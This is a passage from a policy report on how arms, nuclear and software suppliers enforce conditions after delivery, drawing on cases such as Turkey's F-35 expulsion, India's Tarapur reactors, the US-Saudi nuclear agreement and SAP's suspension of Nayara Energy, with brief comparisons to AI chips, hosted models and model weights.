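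Pakistan had paid about $658 million in advance towards its new order, like the recipient in the worked example. The loss was large and certain, but Pakistan continued its nuclear programme.

After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the Clinton administration tried to use the aircraft as leverage again, offering to release them if Pakistan did not test its own. Pakistan tested before the end of the month. The United States gained no leverage from the money either, and that December it agreed to return about $325 million in cash and provide further compensation in goods, including wheat.

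Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme followed a similar course. Turkey planned to buy 100 of these American stealth fighters, and its companies made parts for the whole fleet. It had also ordered the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. The United States feared that the S-400's radar would collect data on how to detect the F-35, and warned Turkey that it could not have both. The first S-400 components arrived in July 2019, and the United States expelled Turkey from the programme within days. The aircraft already built for Turkey stayed in the United States.

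The threat to withhold F-35s failed as leverage, because Turkey completed its purchase of the Russian S-400 and test-fired the system the following year. Withholding the aircraft still worked as a form of control, because Turkey had no F-35s to operate next to an S-400. If Turkey had already received all 100 aircraft, Washington could have stopped supplying parts and updates, but the F-35s and the Russian radar would have been in the same country.

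The Pentagon expected the expulsion to cost the United States money too, at least $500 million to move production of Turkish-made parts. Turkey stepped up work on its own fighter, but the prototypes fly with American engines, so Washington has kept some leverage over that program.

### Refusing consent to retransfer

Switzerland had much less to withhold from Germany, but Germany still complied with the Swiss condition on re-exports. Governments that buy Swiss weapons normally sign a declaration that they will not re-export them without Swiss consent. In 2022 Germany asked for permission to send Ukraine about 12,000 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition for the Gepard, an anti-aircraft gun. Switzerland refused, saying that its laws and neutrality barred it from supplying a country at war. It also refused Denmark's request to re-export armoured vehicles and Spain's request to re-export anti-aircraft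 guns.

Germany had the ammunition in its own depots and could physically have sent it to Ukraine. Switzerland could not have disabled it, and Germany did not need Swiss help to fire it, but Germany still complied. A shipment would have been hard to hide, and Germany had its own interest in such promises being kept, since other countries needed its consent to send German-made Leopard tanks to Ukraine.

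Complying was also easier for Germany because it could get the ammunition another way. The German company Rheinmetall set up a new production line at home and began deliveries for Ukraine in 2023. Switzerland enforced its condition on the rounds it had sold, but it could not keep similar rounds from reaching Ukraine. Swiss arms companies lost standing with European buyers, who now worried about whether they could use Swiss products as they wished in a crisis, and Swiss politicians began moving to relax the law.

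### Software, mission data and intelligence

F-35 operators depend on their supplier in more ways than F-14 operators did. They draw spare parts from a shared international pool and use American-run software to manage maintenance. The aircraft also needs mission data files, which describe the radars and missiles it may encounter so that its computers can recognise them. American facilities produce or help produce these files for most foreign operators.

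In March 2025, many Europeans began to ask whether the F-35 has a "kill switch" that would let Washington disable it remotely, as some manufacturers can do with commercial equipment. The Pentagon office that runs the programme denied that it does, and Belgian and Swiss officials said their countries could fly the aircraft independently. No public evidence shows that a switch exists.

A supplier can make a weapon much less effective without an off-switch by withholding follow-on supply. If the United States stopped all support, a foreign F-35 could still take off the next day. Over the following weeks and months, parts would run short and the mission data would become outdated, so the pilot would be less likely to recognise a new threat. The recipient would therefore have time to look for alternatives, whereas an off-switch would take effect immediately. Israel has reduced its dependence by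 negotiating unusual rights to install its own systems and do its own maintenance.

The United States paused military aid to Ukraine on 3 March 2025, a few days after their presidents quarrelled publicly at the White House, and then suspended intelligence sharing. Ukraine had stocks of ammunition, so the pause in deliveries would have taken time to affect the front. It could not stockpile intelligence in the same way, because a warning of a missile launch is useless a day later. On 11 March, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States restored both military aid and intelligence sharing.

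The pause probably hastened Ukraine's decision to accept the ceasefire, but Ukraine had other reasons to agree. Accepting put pressure on Russia to do the same, and Russia did not accept the same terms. Ukraine also gave up little it considered vital, since the proposal did not require it to surrender any territory.

The episode is unusual because American influence over a partner at war generally declines. Brookings' *Why can't the United States end allies' wars?* (2026) examined the wars in Afghanistan, Yemen, Ukraine and Gaza, using about 30 interviews with senior US officials. It found that the United States has most leverage at the start, when it could insist on shared aims but tends to leave them vague. As a war goes on, the partner becomes more committed to fighting and its interests diverge from America's. The partner may need American weapons just as much as before, but it has more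 reason to defy the United States.

The suspension worried other buyers too. Portugal's defence minister questioned whether his country should choose the F-35, and Canada began a review of its order.

### How often does arms leverage work?

Case studies tend to cover dramatic disputes, so they may mislead readers about how often suppliers succeed. Sislin (1994), in *Arms as Influence*, collected 191 U.S. attempts between 1950 and 1992 to influence a recipient through arms transfers. He used logit analysis, a statistical method for outcomes with two possible values, to test which of 16 factors predicted success.

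He classified 80 attempts, or 42%, as successful. The Cato Institute objects that 30 of these were really purchases, in which the United States exchanged arms for something like access to a military base. Excluding them lowers the rate to 50 out of 161, or 31%. That figure is probably too low, because the calculation removes successful purchases but keeps any attempted purchases that failed.

Washington was more likely to succeed when it used promises or rewards, when it supplied more of the recipient's arms, and when it wanted a change in foreign policy. It was also more likely to succeed with civilian governments and in the first half of the Cold War, when American power was greater. The advantage of rewards fits the theory of gradual delivery, because a promised reward is something the supplier still has. But governments may use threats mainly in disputes they expect to be difficult, which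 would make threats look less effective than they are.

Sislin's results show how well arms work as a bargaining tool in general. Most of these attempts did not involve enforcing a condition on weapons already delivered, and the success rate for those conditions could be higher or lower. This kind of dataset also misses recipients that comply quietly because they expect a penalty.

Tessman and Sullivan reached a more pessimistic conclusion in a later statistical study, *Bang for the Buck?*. They used data on events between 1990 and 2004 to measure how far recipients of American military aid cooperated with the United States. With few exceptions, more aid led to less cooperation, a pattern they call reverse leverage. Recipients that cooperated also tended to receive less aid afterwards, so Washington was not rewarding cooperation.

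One possible explanation is that the United States gives more military aid to countries that disagree with it and need persuading. The published version of the study, *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (Sullivan, Tessman and Li, 2011), tries to account for this by controlling for how similar US and recipient preferences already were, but the cause remains uncertain. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026) accepts that conditional military aid is associated with less security cooperation, but proposes that counterterrorism assistance works as insurance.

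Recipients can also put pressure on suppliers. *Arms for influence?* uses cases of American arms sales to argue that junior partners often extract more from a major power by questioning its loyalty. If the supplier's officials fear looking disloyal, they will hesitate to withhold anything, however much the recipient depends on it.

Supply relationships seem to last. *Arming the new Sheriff in Town* (Mehrl 2025) compared changes of leadership with arms orders around the world and found no support for the idea that new leaders order less from their predecessors' suppliers. This helps a supplier that relies on future sales. But a recipient can keep buying and still break its promises, as the $46 billion of sales in GAO's audit shows.

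### Which conditions held?

Suppliers were best able to enforce conditions on acts that they could see and that the recipient could do without. Germany could not secretly give Swiss ammunition to Ukraine, and it had another way to supply ammunition for the same gun. Turkey's invasion of Cyprus, its purchase of Russian missiles and Pakistan's nuclear tests were also visible, but each government thought that its security or independence was at stake and accepted the penalty.

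Conditions on battlefield use are the hardest to enforce, because inspectors rarely see how a recipient uses its weapons and the supplier often wants the recipient to win. But Ukraine, for example, largely respected American limits on firing US-supplied missiles into Russia until the United States relaxed them in 2024. Prohibited strikes would have been easy to detect, and Ukraine depended on the United States for more missiles and much of its intelligence. If a recipient broke a promise not to rent AI chips to a banned user, the breach would be harder to detect.

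While a recipient depends on its supplier for upkeep, the supplier can bargain, but that dependence does not last indefinitely. When American support stopped, Turkey's air force was in serious trouble within months, whereas Iran, which had no prospect of regaining that support, found ways to keep its F-14s flying for decades. A supplier that wants to use spare parts as leverage therefore has to offer to restore them before the recipient learns to manage without them.

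## What have nuclear suppliers managed to enforce after delivery?

A nuclear power reactor can run for 60 years, but its operator has to replace part of the fuel every year or two. A supplier that also provides the fuel can therefore threaten to withhold the next load long after delivering the reactor. Spare parts give arms suppliers similar leverage, but Iran's technicians could improvise parts for the F-14, whereas most countries don't have the industry needed to make reactor fuel.

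### Why refuelling renews leverage

Most power reactors run on enriched uranium. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily, and enrichment raises that share to 3–5%. Operators typically shut a reactor down every 18 to 24 months and replace about a third of the fuel.

A 1,000-megawatt reactor generates roughly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, worth $400 million at 5 cents each, and its fuel costs perhaps a tenth of that. A supplier that refuses one load of fuel can idle a plant that cost the recipient billions. In the model's terms, W stays high while the reactor has years left to run, because the supplier can always withhold the next load.

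How soon a fuel cut-off stops a reactor depends on where the reactor is in its refuelling cycle. With an 18-month cycle, an operator that has just refuelled can carry on for 18 months, while one that is about to refuel has to stop almost at once. A spare load in storage adds 18 months either way. Uranium fuel keeps for years and takes up little room, so a cautious government can stockpile it. In 2006 the United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve meant to protect India's reactors from interruptions throughout their working lives, even though such a reserve would weaken future American leverage.

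Many mines produce uranium, but changing fuel suppliers is slow because manufacturers build fuel assemblies for a particular reactor design. Ukraine first tested American-made fuel in its Soviet-designed reactors in 2005 and did not stop buying Russian fuel until 2022. Heavy-water reactors, however, can run on unenriched uranium, so a country with its own mines can learn to fuel them itself.

Enrichment also matters because the same machines can produce uranium for a bomb if they run for longer. A supplier that lets a recipient enrich uranium therefore makes a bomb easier to build and gives up some of the leverage it would need to punish the recipient for building one. Used fuel provides a second route to a bomb because it contains plutonium formed in the reactor, which reprocessing separates chemically for new fuel or for weapons.

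### The legal tools

The United States can export reactors, their critical parts or reactor fuel only under a framework agreement that meets section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026). Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 of these "123 agreements" in force.

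The law sets nine conditions, which date from the 1970s. The president can waive them only if Congress then votes to approve the agreement. The nonproliferation analyst Squassoni told a Senate committee that one reason for the conditions was India's 1974 nuclear test, and another was that Brazil, Pakistan and South Korea had openly tried to buy enrichment or reprocessing plants from America's allies.

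Under its agreement with the United States, a recipient needs American consent before it enriches or reprocesses supplied material or transfers it to another country. The same requirement covers material made with supplied equipment, such as the plutonium produced when an American-supplied reactor burns Australian uranium.

A recipient must also accept safeguards, the inspections and record-keeping that show whether nuclear material has gone missing. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count fuel assemblies, seal containers, install cameras and compare their findings with the operator's records. Safeguards on supplied material and equipment continue permanently, even after the 123 agreement expires. Arms suppliers also claim lasting rights over their weapons, but no international inspectorate checks whether recipients respect them.

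A supplier's right to demand its goods back is hard to enforce. *TITLE 42* of the US Code requires nuclear cooperation agreements to give the United States this right if the recipient explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement. By then the recipient may already have a bomb. Fresh fuel can be shipped back, but a reactor that has operated for years is radioactive and encased in concrete, and no supplier has ever taken back a power reactor under such a right. Under its agreement with India, the United States would also have to pay fair market value for anything it reclaimed.

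Fuel take-back is more practical. The supplier leases or sells the fuel on condition that the operator returns it after use, which removes the plutonium from the country. Used fuel has to cool for several years before it can be moved, so some of it is always on site.

These rights cover only what the supplier provided and what came from it. A country could still enrich its own uranium in its own machines. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates gave up that option by promising never to enrich or reprocess, and American officials began to call such a promise the "gold standard". FPRI, a think tank in Philadelphia, notes that Vietnam made a similar promise only in the legally non-binding preamble to its agreement (2026). Menton finds that only the UAE's and Taiwan's agreements meet the standard.

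A recipient facing strict terms can look for another seller. To limit this, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's test. Its 48 members agree on common conditions of sale, but these conditions are not binding. In 2001 Russia sent India fuel over the objections of most other members. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from its conditions, according to NTI, an American nonproliferation organisation.

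### Two reactors in India

India had received two kinds of reactor from abroad before it tested a bomb, and its suppliers had very different means of responding.

In 1956 Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States supplied its heavy water. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but Canada did not insist on inspections. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, which India learned to make into fuel itself, so Canada could not stop the reactor by withholding fuel.

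India also built a reprocessing plant. In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would reassess its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian technology for an explosive device. Gandhi did not accept his reading of the agreement. In May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS, called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied that it had broken any promise.

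Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. This did India some harm, because it was still building the second of two Canadian-designed power reactors in Rajasthan, which did not enter service until 1981. But CIRUS kept running until 2010, and Indian engineers used what they had learned from it to build a larger reactor, Dhruva.

Inspections at CIRUS would have shown Canada that India was separating plutonium from the reactor's fuel years before India's nuclear explosion. Canada could then have withheld two power reactors, instead of the half of one it had left to withhold after the explosion.

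The United States was in a stronger position at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, where American companies built two power reactors that needed enriched uranium, which India could not make itself. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States agreed to supply the fuel for 30 years and India agreed to accept safeguards on the plant.

In 1978 Congress barred nuclear exports to any country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) unless it opened all its nuclear sites to inspection. India refused. President Jimmy Carter approved more fuel for Tarapur in 1980, and the Senate came within two votes of blocking it. India complained that the United States was breaking a 30-year promise. This was a fair complaint, because the 1963 agreement had required inspections only at Tarapur. The United States was now using India's dependence on fuel to seek wider inspections than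 it had asked for when it sold the reactors.

In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would take over supplying Tarapur's fuel. China and then Russia later replaced France. The American cut-off failed in its larger aim, since India never opened its other nuclear sites to full inspection. Safeguards at Tarapur continued, though, and when the 1963 agreement expired in 1993, India accepted a new arrangement with the IAEA.

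The original condition survived partly because the replacement suppliers also wanted inspections. A rival seller weakens the first supplier's leverage less if it asks for the same condition. India also gave up little by complying, because it had other reactors for making plutonium.

India's penalty eventually lapsed, although India kept its nuclear weapons. The United States concluded a 123 agreement with India in 2008 and later consented to India's reprocessing of material it covered, according to NTI.

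### Russian fuel for Bushehr

Russia completed Iran's first power reactor, at Bushehr, under a contract signed in 1995. The United States objected for years, fearing that Iran would extract plutonium from the used fuel. In 2005 Russia and Iran agreed that Russia would supply the fuel and take it back after use, and the IAEA would inspect the plant.

Russia held back the first fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor in 2007. It blamed late payments, though many Western officials suspected that it was pressing Iran to comply with the UN Security Council's demand to stop enriching uranium. The fuel began to arrive that December and the reactor started up in 2011, even though Iran had not stopped enriching.

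The arrangement has worked well at Bushehr. There is no public evidence that Iran has diverted plutonium from the reactor, and IAEA inspectors would have a good chance of noticing missing fuel assemblies. But Iran's enrichment plants used Iranian-built centrifuges and Iranian uranium, so supplying fuel gave Russia control over how Iran used one reactor but very little influence over its other nuclear facilities. The Russian supply did weaken one Iranian argument for enrichment, since Bushehr did not need Iranian fuel.

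### South Korea and Taiwan

The strongest examples of successful pressure involve recipients that needed much more than fuel. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two divisions there. In 1975 it contracted with a French company for a reprocessing plant.

South Korea was also negotiating to buy a Canadian reactor and needed a US government loan to buy a second American reactor. Canada made its sale depend on South Korea's nuclear commitments, and Washington held up the loan. American officials warned that the whole relationship was at stake, including military protection against North Korea. South Korea cancelled the French plant in January 1976. France had not yet delivered it, so Washington did not have to make South Korea give up a working facility.

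Taiwan already had more of the technology, including a Canadian research reactor similar to CIRUS and a small reprocessing laboratory it had built. Under American pressure, it promised in 1976 not to reprocess. The next year, after inspectors found irregularities, the United States made it dismantle the laboratory. Taiwan depended on the United States for reactor fuel and arms, and few other countries would sell it either one.

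Despite its promise, Taiwan resumed secret work in the 1980s. The United States learned about it from Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who was also a CIA informant. In 1988 Chang left for the United States, and Washington forced Taiwan to close the research reactor. Taiwan had cheated when it thought it could avoid detection, even though it had so much to lose, but the United States had enough leverage to end the programme once it found out.

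### When does nuclear pressure work?

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that West German leaders kept pursuing nuclear weapons through the 1950s and 1960s because they doubted that American protection would last. They gave up after Washington threatened to withdraw it, and West Germany signed the NPT in 1969. Many scholars had thought that American protection removed West Germany's reason to want nuclear weapons.

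According to Gerzhoy, such threats succeed only if the recipient depends on its ally for defence and believes that complying will keep the ally from leaving. The second condition is hard to meet, because a threat to leave may convince the recipient that it needs its own bomb. South Korea started its programme largely for this reason.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the risk of economic and political sanctions deters governments from starting weapons programmes, so the poor record of sanctions against programmes already under way is misleading. Since the late 1970s, when American law made sanctions a credible threat, countries that depend on the United States have mostly not started programmes. The countries that did start had little to lose, so sanctions against them usually failed. South Korea and Taiwan had begun earlier, before they knew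 how severe the reaction would be.

The argument is plausible, but this kind of deterrence is hard to prove because a programme that never began leaves few records. Fewer countries may have wanted the bomb after the 1970s for other reasons, including the spread of the NPT, and statistical controls can remove only some of this doubt. Gerzhoy's account rests mainly on West Germany, and historians disagree about how determined that country was to get the bomb.

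Enforcement also depends on whether the supplier acts, as Pakistan's case shows. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States wanted Pakistan's help, and in 1981 it waived the sanctions and offered $3.2 billion in new aid. Pakistan depended heavily on the United States during the following decade but still built a bomb.

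### The US–Saudi agreement

Saudi Arabia has no power reactor yet, so American leverage over its nuclear programme should be near its highest. The two countries' energy ministers signed a 123 agreement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and President Trump sent it to Congress in August.

The U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement would last 30 years. Two Democratic senators expected a vote in early December on a resolution to block it, but the resolution was unlikely to pass, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the agreement will probably take effect later in December, but the new Democratic Congress could still obstruct it.

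Enrichment is the most disputed part of the agreement. The United States and Saudi Arabia will spend two years studying whether Saudi Arabia should enrich uranium covered by the agreement, and both must consent in writing before enrichment can begin. Saudi Arabia could enrich up to 5% at first, and up to 20% after a further study. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that favours strict limits, warns that reaching 20% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. It adds that the United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

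Since the George W. Bush administration, Washington has required new nuclear partners to accept the Additional Protocol, which lets IAEA inspectors visit places that a government has not declared as nuclear sites. Saudi Arabia refused and accepted a narrower arrangement instead. Inspectors can enter with 24 hours' notice, but only at sites where the kingdom cooperates with the United States. The Arms Control Association thinks this would help detect theft of supplied material but would do much less to expose a secret programme. The Bushehr deal had the same limitation, with good checks on the supplied plant and weaker ones elsewhere.

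Richard Nephew, a former US sanctions official, takes a more favourable view in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026). He notes that the text bars the transfer of secret enrichment designs and also covers uranium conversion, the step before enrichment. Most importantly, Saudi Arabia agrees to work with American and other approved suppliers on every part of its programme, which Nephew thinks effectively gives Washington a veto over Saudi projects.

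The strength of that veto depends on details that are not public. Menton points out that the published text does not say how long any exclusive arrangement would last, and that two letters accompanying the agreement remain secret. According to a press report cited by the Arms Control Association, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years if the study goes against an American-built plant. If that report is right, Saudi Arabia could wait out the restriction and still have 20 years of the agreement left. It also has other possible suppliers, since it has already sought reactor bids from Russia, China, France and South Korea.

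An enrichment plant on Saudi soil would also shift leverage toward Saudi Arabia. The United States might build it as a "black box", where Americans run the machines and Saudi staff have no access to them. The Arms Control Association warns that Saudi Arabia could seize the plant if relations broke down, much as the host governments Vernon described seized mines. Saudi-made fuel could also replace American fuel. Russia's state company Rosatom prefers reactor contracts that include fuel for the plant's whole life, which brings in revenue and keeps the customer dependent.

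Some existing penalties would barely affect a rich recipient. The US Glenn amendment cuts off American aid to countries that import reprocessing technology. Saudi Arabia would lose about $5 million in economic aid, while the United States receives $4 billion to $5 billion a year from the kingdom, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The United States would therefore have far more to lose from a dispute.

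Generous terms for one recipient can also weaken a condition on another. The UAE's agreement allows it to seek changes if a neighbour gets a better deal from Washington, so the Saudi agreement may end the UAE's promise never to enrich uranium.

Trump has said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established relations with Israel. The agreement does not require this. He can still press Saudi Arabia to join by withholding American exports, but that threat will weaken as the country receives its reactors.

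### Which features carry over to AI?

Hosted access is the closest AI counterpart to reactor fuel. Each request uses some of the supplier's computing time, the supplier can count the requests, and the customer keeps needing more. Hosted access is also harder to stockpile than fuel, because a reactor operator can store a spare load but a company cannot get answers in advance to questions it has not yet thought of.

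AI chips are more like CIRUS. They last for years and inspectors can count them, but they run on electricity, which the recipient can get without the supplier. The closest equivalent to refuelling is buying replacement chips, which an operator can put off. A chip that stopped working unless the supplier renewed its licence would create an artificial need for refuelling.

Model weights have no equivalent of refuelling, and nuclear accounting does not work for them either. Inspectors can detect missing plutonium because the amount that enters a plant has to match what leaves or remains. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms as the amount from which a country could make a bomb, so it knows roughly how large a shortfall it has to detect. Copying a weights file leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to detect. Taking the weights back also fails, because the recipient can keep a copy.

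Some legal rights carry over more easily to AI. A 123 agreement covers plutonium made in a supplied reactor, and a contract for model weights could cover fine-tuned versions. AI suppliers could also coordinate with each other. These arrangements would help a supplier punish a breach it had discovered, but not find a hidden copy.

Nuclear suppliers have also had their technology copied. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working in the Netherlands, took home designs for enrichment centrifuges. Pakistan used them to build its own plant, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Suppliers could not recover the designs by cutting off fuel or through safeguards agreements. The Saudi agreement therefore withholds such designs, even if the United States agrees to build an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia.

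## How do software licensors enforce terms after installation?

Programs are as easy to copy as model weights, so software suppliers gain little by taking a copy back. Instead, they make programs depend on something the supplier keeps, such as a key, the supply of updates or the computer that runs the program.

A software supplier, or licensor, usually keeps the copyright and sells a licence, which is permission to use the program on stated terms. Its options when a user breaks those terms depend largely on how it delivered the program.

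### Four licensing arrangements

Software under a perpetual license runs for as long as the user has a machine to run it on. If the licensor withdraws, it can refuse to provide new versions, repairs and advice, but the installed program still works. The user feels the loss when something changes, for example when a new tax rule requires a different invoice or hackers find a flaw that the licensor won't fix.

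Software that needs periodic activation stops working unless the licensor renews its permission. The program may contact the licensor's server every few weeks, or it may read a key file with an expiry date. If the licensor refuses to issue a new key, a user whose current key has eleven months left can keep using the program until then. A skilled user may also be able to remove the check, because the whole program is on the user's machine.

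A subscriber pays monthly or yearly to run the program and receive updates. Most subscriptions also include an activation check. Microsoft's office programs, for instance, have to contact the company about once a month. If they can't, the user can read documents but not edit them. Without such a check, a lapsed subscriber loses the updates and the legal right to use the program, but can still run it.

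With hosted access, where the program runs on the licensor's servers, the licensor can close the account in minutes. The user may also lose any of its own files stored there.

| Arrangement | What the licensor can stop | When the user feels it | How the user can cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual copy | New versions, repairs, advice | Months or years later | Keep running the old version |
| Periodic activation | The program, at the next renewal | When the current key expires | Buy long keys in advance, or remove the check |
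| Subscription with updates | Updates, and usually the program | Days to months later | Remove the check and accept an ageing program |
| Service on the licensor's servers | Everything | At once | Keep backups and a second provider |

In the model, *r* is the share of delivered value that the supplier can disable. It is zero for a perpetual copy and can be close to one for a copy that needs activation, if the activation check is hard to remove.

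### Withdrawals in Russia, India and China

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and many other Western companies stopped new sales in Russia within weeks. Programs that Russian companies had installed on their own servers generally kept running, though often without official support. In December 2023 the EU restricted supplies of business-management and design software to Russian companies, and in March 2024 Microsoft and SAP began cutting off Russian customers' access to their cloud services. Those customers had about three months to move to other software, while companies with installed copies could spread the move over several years.

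The EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, on 18 July 2025 because the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it. Later that month, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, cutting off email and cloud access (Bar and Bench, *Delhi High Court, Microsoft and Nayara*). Nayara complained that it could not reach its own data despite having "fully paid-up licences" (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025).

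Nayara got temporary email from the Indian company Rediff (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*) and sued Microsoft. The Delhi High Court issued notice of the case on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). The court closed the case but left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. Microsoft said it was in talks with the EU about service continuity (Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025)), so the lawsuit may not have been the only reason for the reversal.

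The German company SAP, whose software Nayara used to run its business, stopped supporting Nayara on 24 July. The installed programs still worked, but Nayara lost patches, expert help and the keys it needed to modify the software or move it to new hardware. The loss became more serious in September, when India changed its sales tax. Nayara said it could not install the necessary updates and so could not issue invoices under the new rules, according to Outlook Business' *Indo-Russian Oil Refiner Nayara Seeks to Restore SAP Software Services*.

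Besides its software trouble, Nayara had to scale back refining that summer because it was short of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*, 2025). By late September, its operations and sales were recovering thanks to government support and workarounds (Bloomberg Government, *Sanction-Hit Indian Refiner Nayara Is Clawing Its Way Back*, 2025).

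In May 2025, the US government restricted software for a much larger group of customers. It told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to supply China with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to design and test chips before manufacture. Wccftech's *Trump Administration Removes Chip Design Software Restrictions On China* reported, citing a Cadence filing, that the restriction also covered re-exports and transfers within China.

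The US government lifted the restriction on 2 July, less than six weeks after the first letters. Hemmelgarn (2025) announced in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* that Siemens had since restored full access to the affected software and resumed sales and support in China. Designers with unexpired keys could probably have kept using the tools on their own machines in the meantime, so a longer restriction would have hurt them much more.

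Washington banned sales of chip design software to China in retaliation for China's slow approval of exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, according to Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025). The Chinese designers had not broken their licences. Tom's Hardware's *White House lifts chip design export ban on China* describes lifting the ban as part of a compromise over those metals. The software gave Washington leverage because Chinese designers had no equally good substitute, but rare earths gave China leverage over American manufacturers too.

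### What a court can do

A licensor can sue a user for breach of contract, copyright infringement, or both. Copyright is often the stronger claim because a US court can order the infringer to stop and can impound the copies. In some cases, the court can also award up to $150,000 per work without proof of the licensor's losses.

But a user can break a licence without infringing copyright. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), a US appeals court held that people who used a program to play World of Warcraft for them broke the game's terms but did not infringe copyright, because using the program did not involve copying or any other right that copyright reserves to the owner. By the same reasoning, a user who promises not to design weapons with a program and then designs them may have broken only a contract. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate for financial loss, and a licensor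 that has received its full fee may have lost nothing.

Even a successful copyright claim may win the licensor little money. The US Navy installed a program from the German company Bitmanagement on hundreds of thousands of computers without using the agreed tool to limit simultaneous users. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that this was infringement, but the trial court awarded Bitmanagement $154,400 in 2022. The company could not have obtained an injunction ordering the Navy to stop, because US law allows only damages when the federal government infringes a copyright.

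All these remedies depend on a court that can act against the user, for example by seizing its property or fining its managers. A California judgment has little effect on a company whose staff and assets are all in Russia, unless a Russian court will enforce it. In March 2022 a court in Kirov cited Western sanctions when it rejected a trademark claim by the British company behind the cartoon Peppa Pig. An appeals court reversed the decision in June, so Russian courts had not shut out Western owners completely, but the first ruling showed that such claims had become uncertain.

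The user's home court can also order the licensor to keep supplying. Nayara at first failed to get the Delhi High Court to make SAP restore its support. In *Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr* (2025), Bansal refused immediate relief on 23 September 2025 after a first reading of the EU sanctions and the support contract. Under the contract, SAP would not be liable if export laws forced it to suspend the service.

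A year later, another judge took the opposite view and ordered SAP's Indian subsidiary to resume all its support at once. Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026) reported the order, which was made on 21 September 2026. The judge found that the agreement gave Indian law priority over foreign rules, and that the suspension appeared to breach the agreement. SAP had argued that its German parent could face criminal liability under the EU sanctions, but the judge replied that the subsidiary was an Indian company and could provide the service. In November the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported an order for the support to continue.

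This ruling was interim and does not mean that Indian courts will always disregard foreign sanctions. In another case, an Indian court accepted a bank's refusal to deal with a customer, partly because their contract required compliance with sanctions, according to Chambers and Partners' *Sanctions 2026* (2026). But a supplier that operates through a local subsidiary should expect courts in the recipient's country to have some power over it. Those courts may act slowly. Nayara went without SAP's support for almost fourteen months.

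### Disabling software without a court order

A licensor may prefer to disable the software rather than go to court. American lawyers call this electronic self-help, by analogy with the rule that lets a lender repossess a car without a court order.

The best-known dispute was between the cosmetics company Revlon and Logisticon, a software firm that was building a stock-control program for Revlon's warehouses in stages. Logisticon could dial into Revlon's computers to develop and test the program. Revlon was dissatisfied with the first stage and said it would withhold part of the payment and cancel the rest of the contract. In October 1990 Logisticon dialled in, disabled the program and offered to restore it once Revlon paid. According to *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors* (Gitter, 1993), operations at Revlon's two main distribution centres stopped for three days, delaying $20 million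 of deliveries. Revlon sued, but the companies settled on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether Logisticon had been entitled to disable the program.

Licensors had some legal basis for disabling software remotely. Under US commercial law, a lender or lessor with the right kind of contract may repossess goods, or make them unusable without removing them, as long as it doesn't breach the peace. Gitter points out that this limit exists to prevent violence, which is unlikely when the licensor works over a telephone line. Courts had also tolerated some trickery, including by creditors who posed as piano tuners to recover a piano.

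Revlon could reply that it had let Logisticon into its computers only to develop and test the program, and that federal law forbids exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2021 by ruling that a bad purpose alone does not make permitted access a crime, but deliberately damaging a computer without authorisation is still a crime.

Early cases suggest that a licensor should write the right to deactivate software into the contract. A federal court in Minnesota upheld a deactivation in 1991 because the contract authorised it. In 1988, an Oklahoma court stopped a licensor from using a disabling device it had not disclosed, and a Missouri court later imposed punitive damages on a programmer who used a software lock to enforce a contract.

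Gitter would have barred self-help in most software disputes, mainly because the harm it causes can far exceed the value of the software. A small licensor facing a customer that can afford years of litigation might be an exception, but Gitter warned that using self-help could ruin the licensor's reputation.

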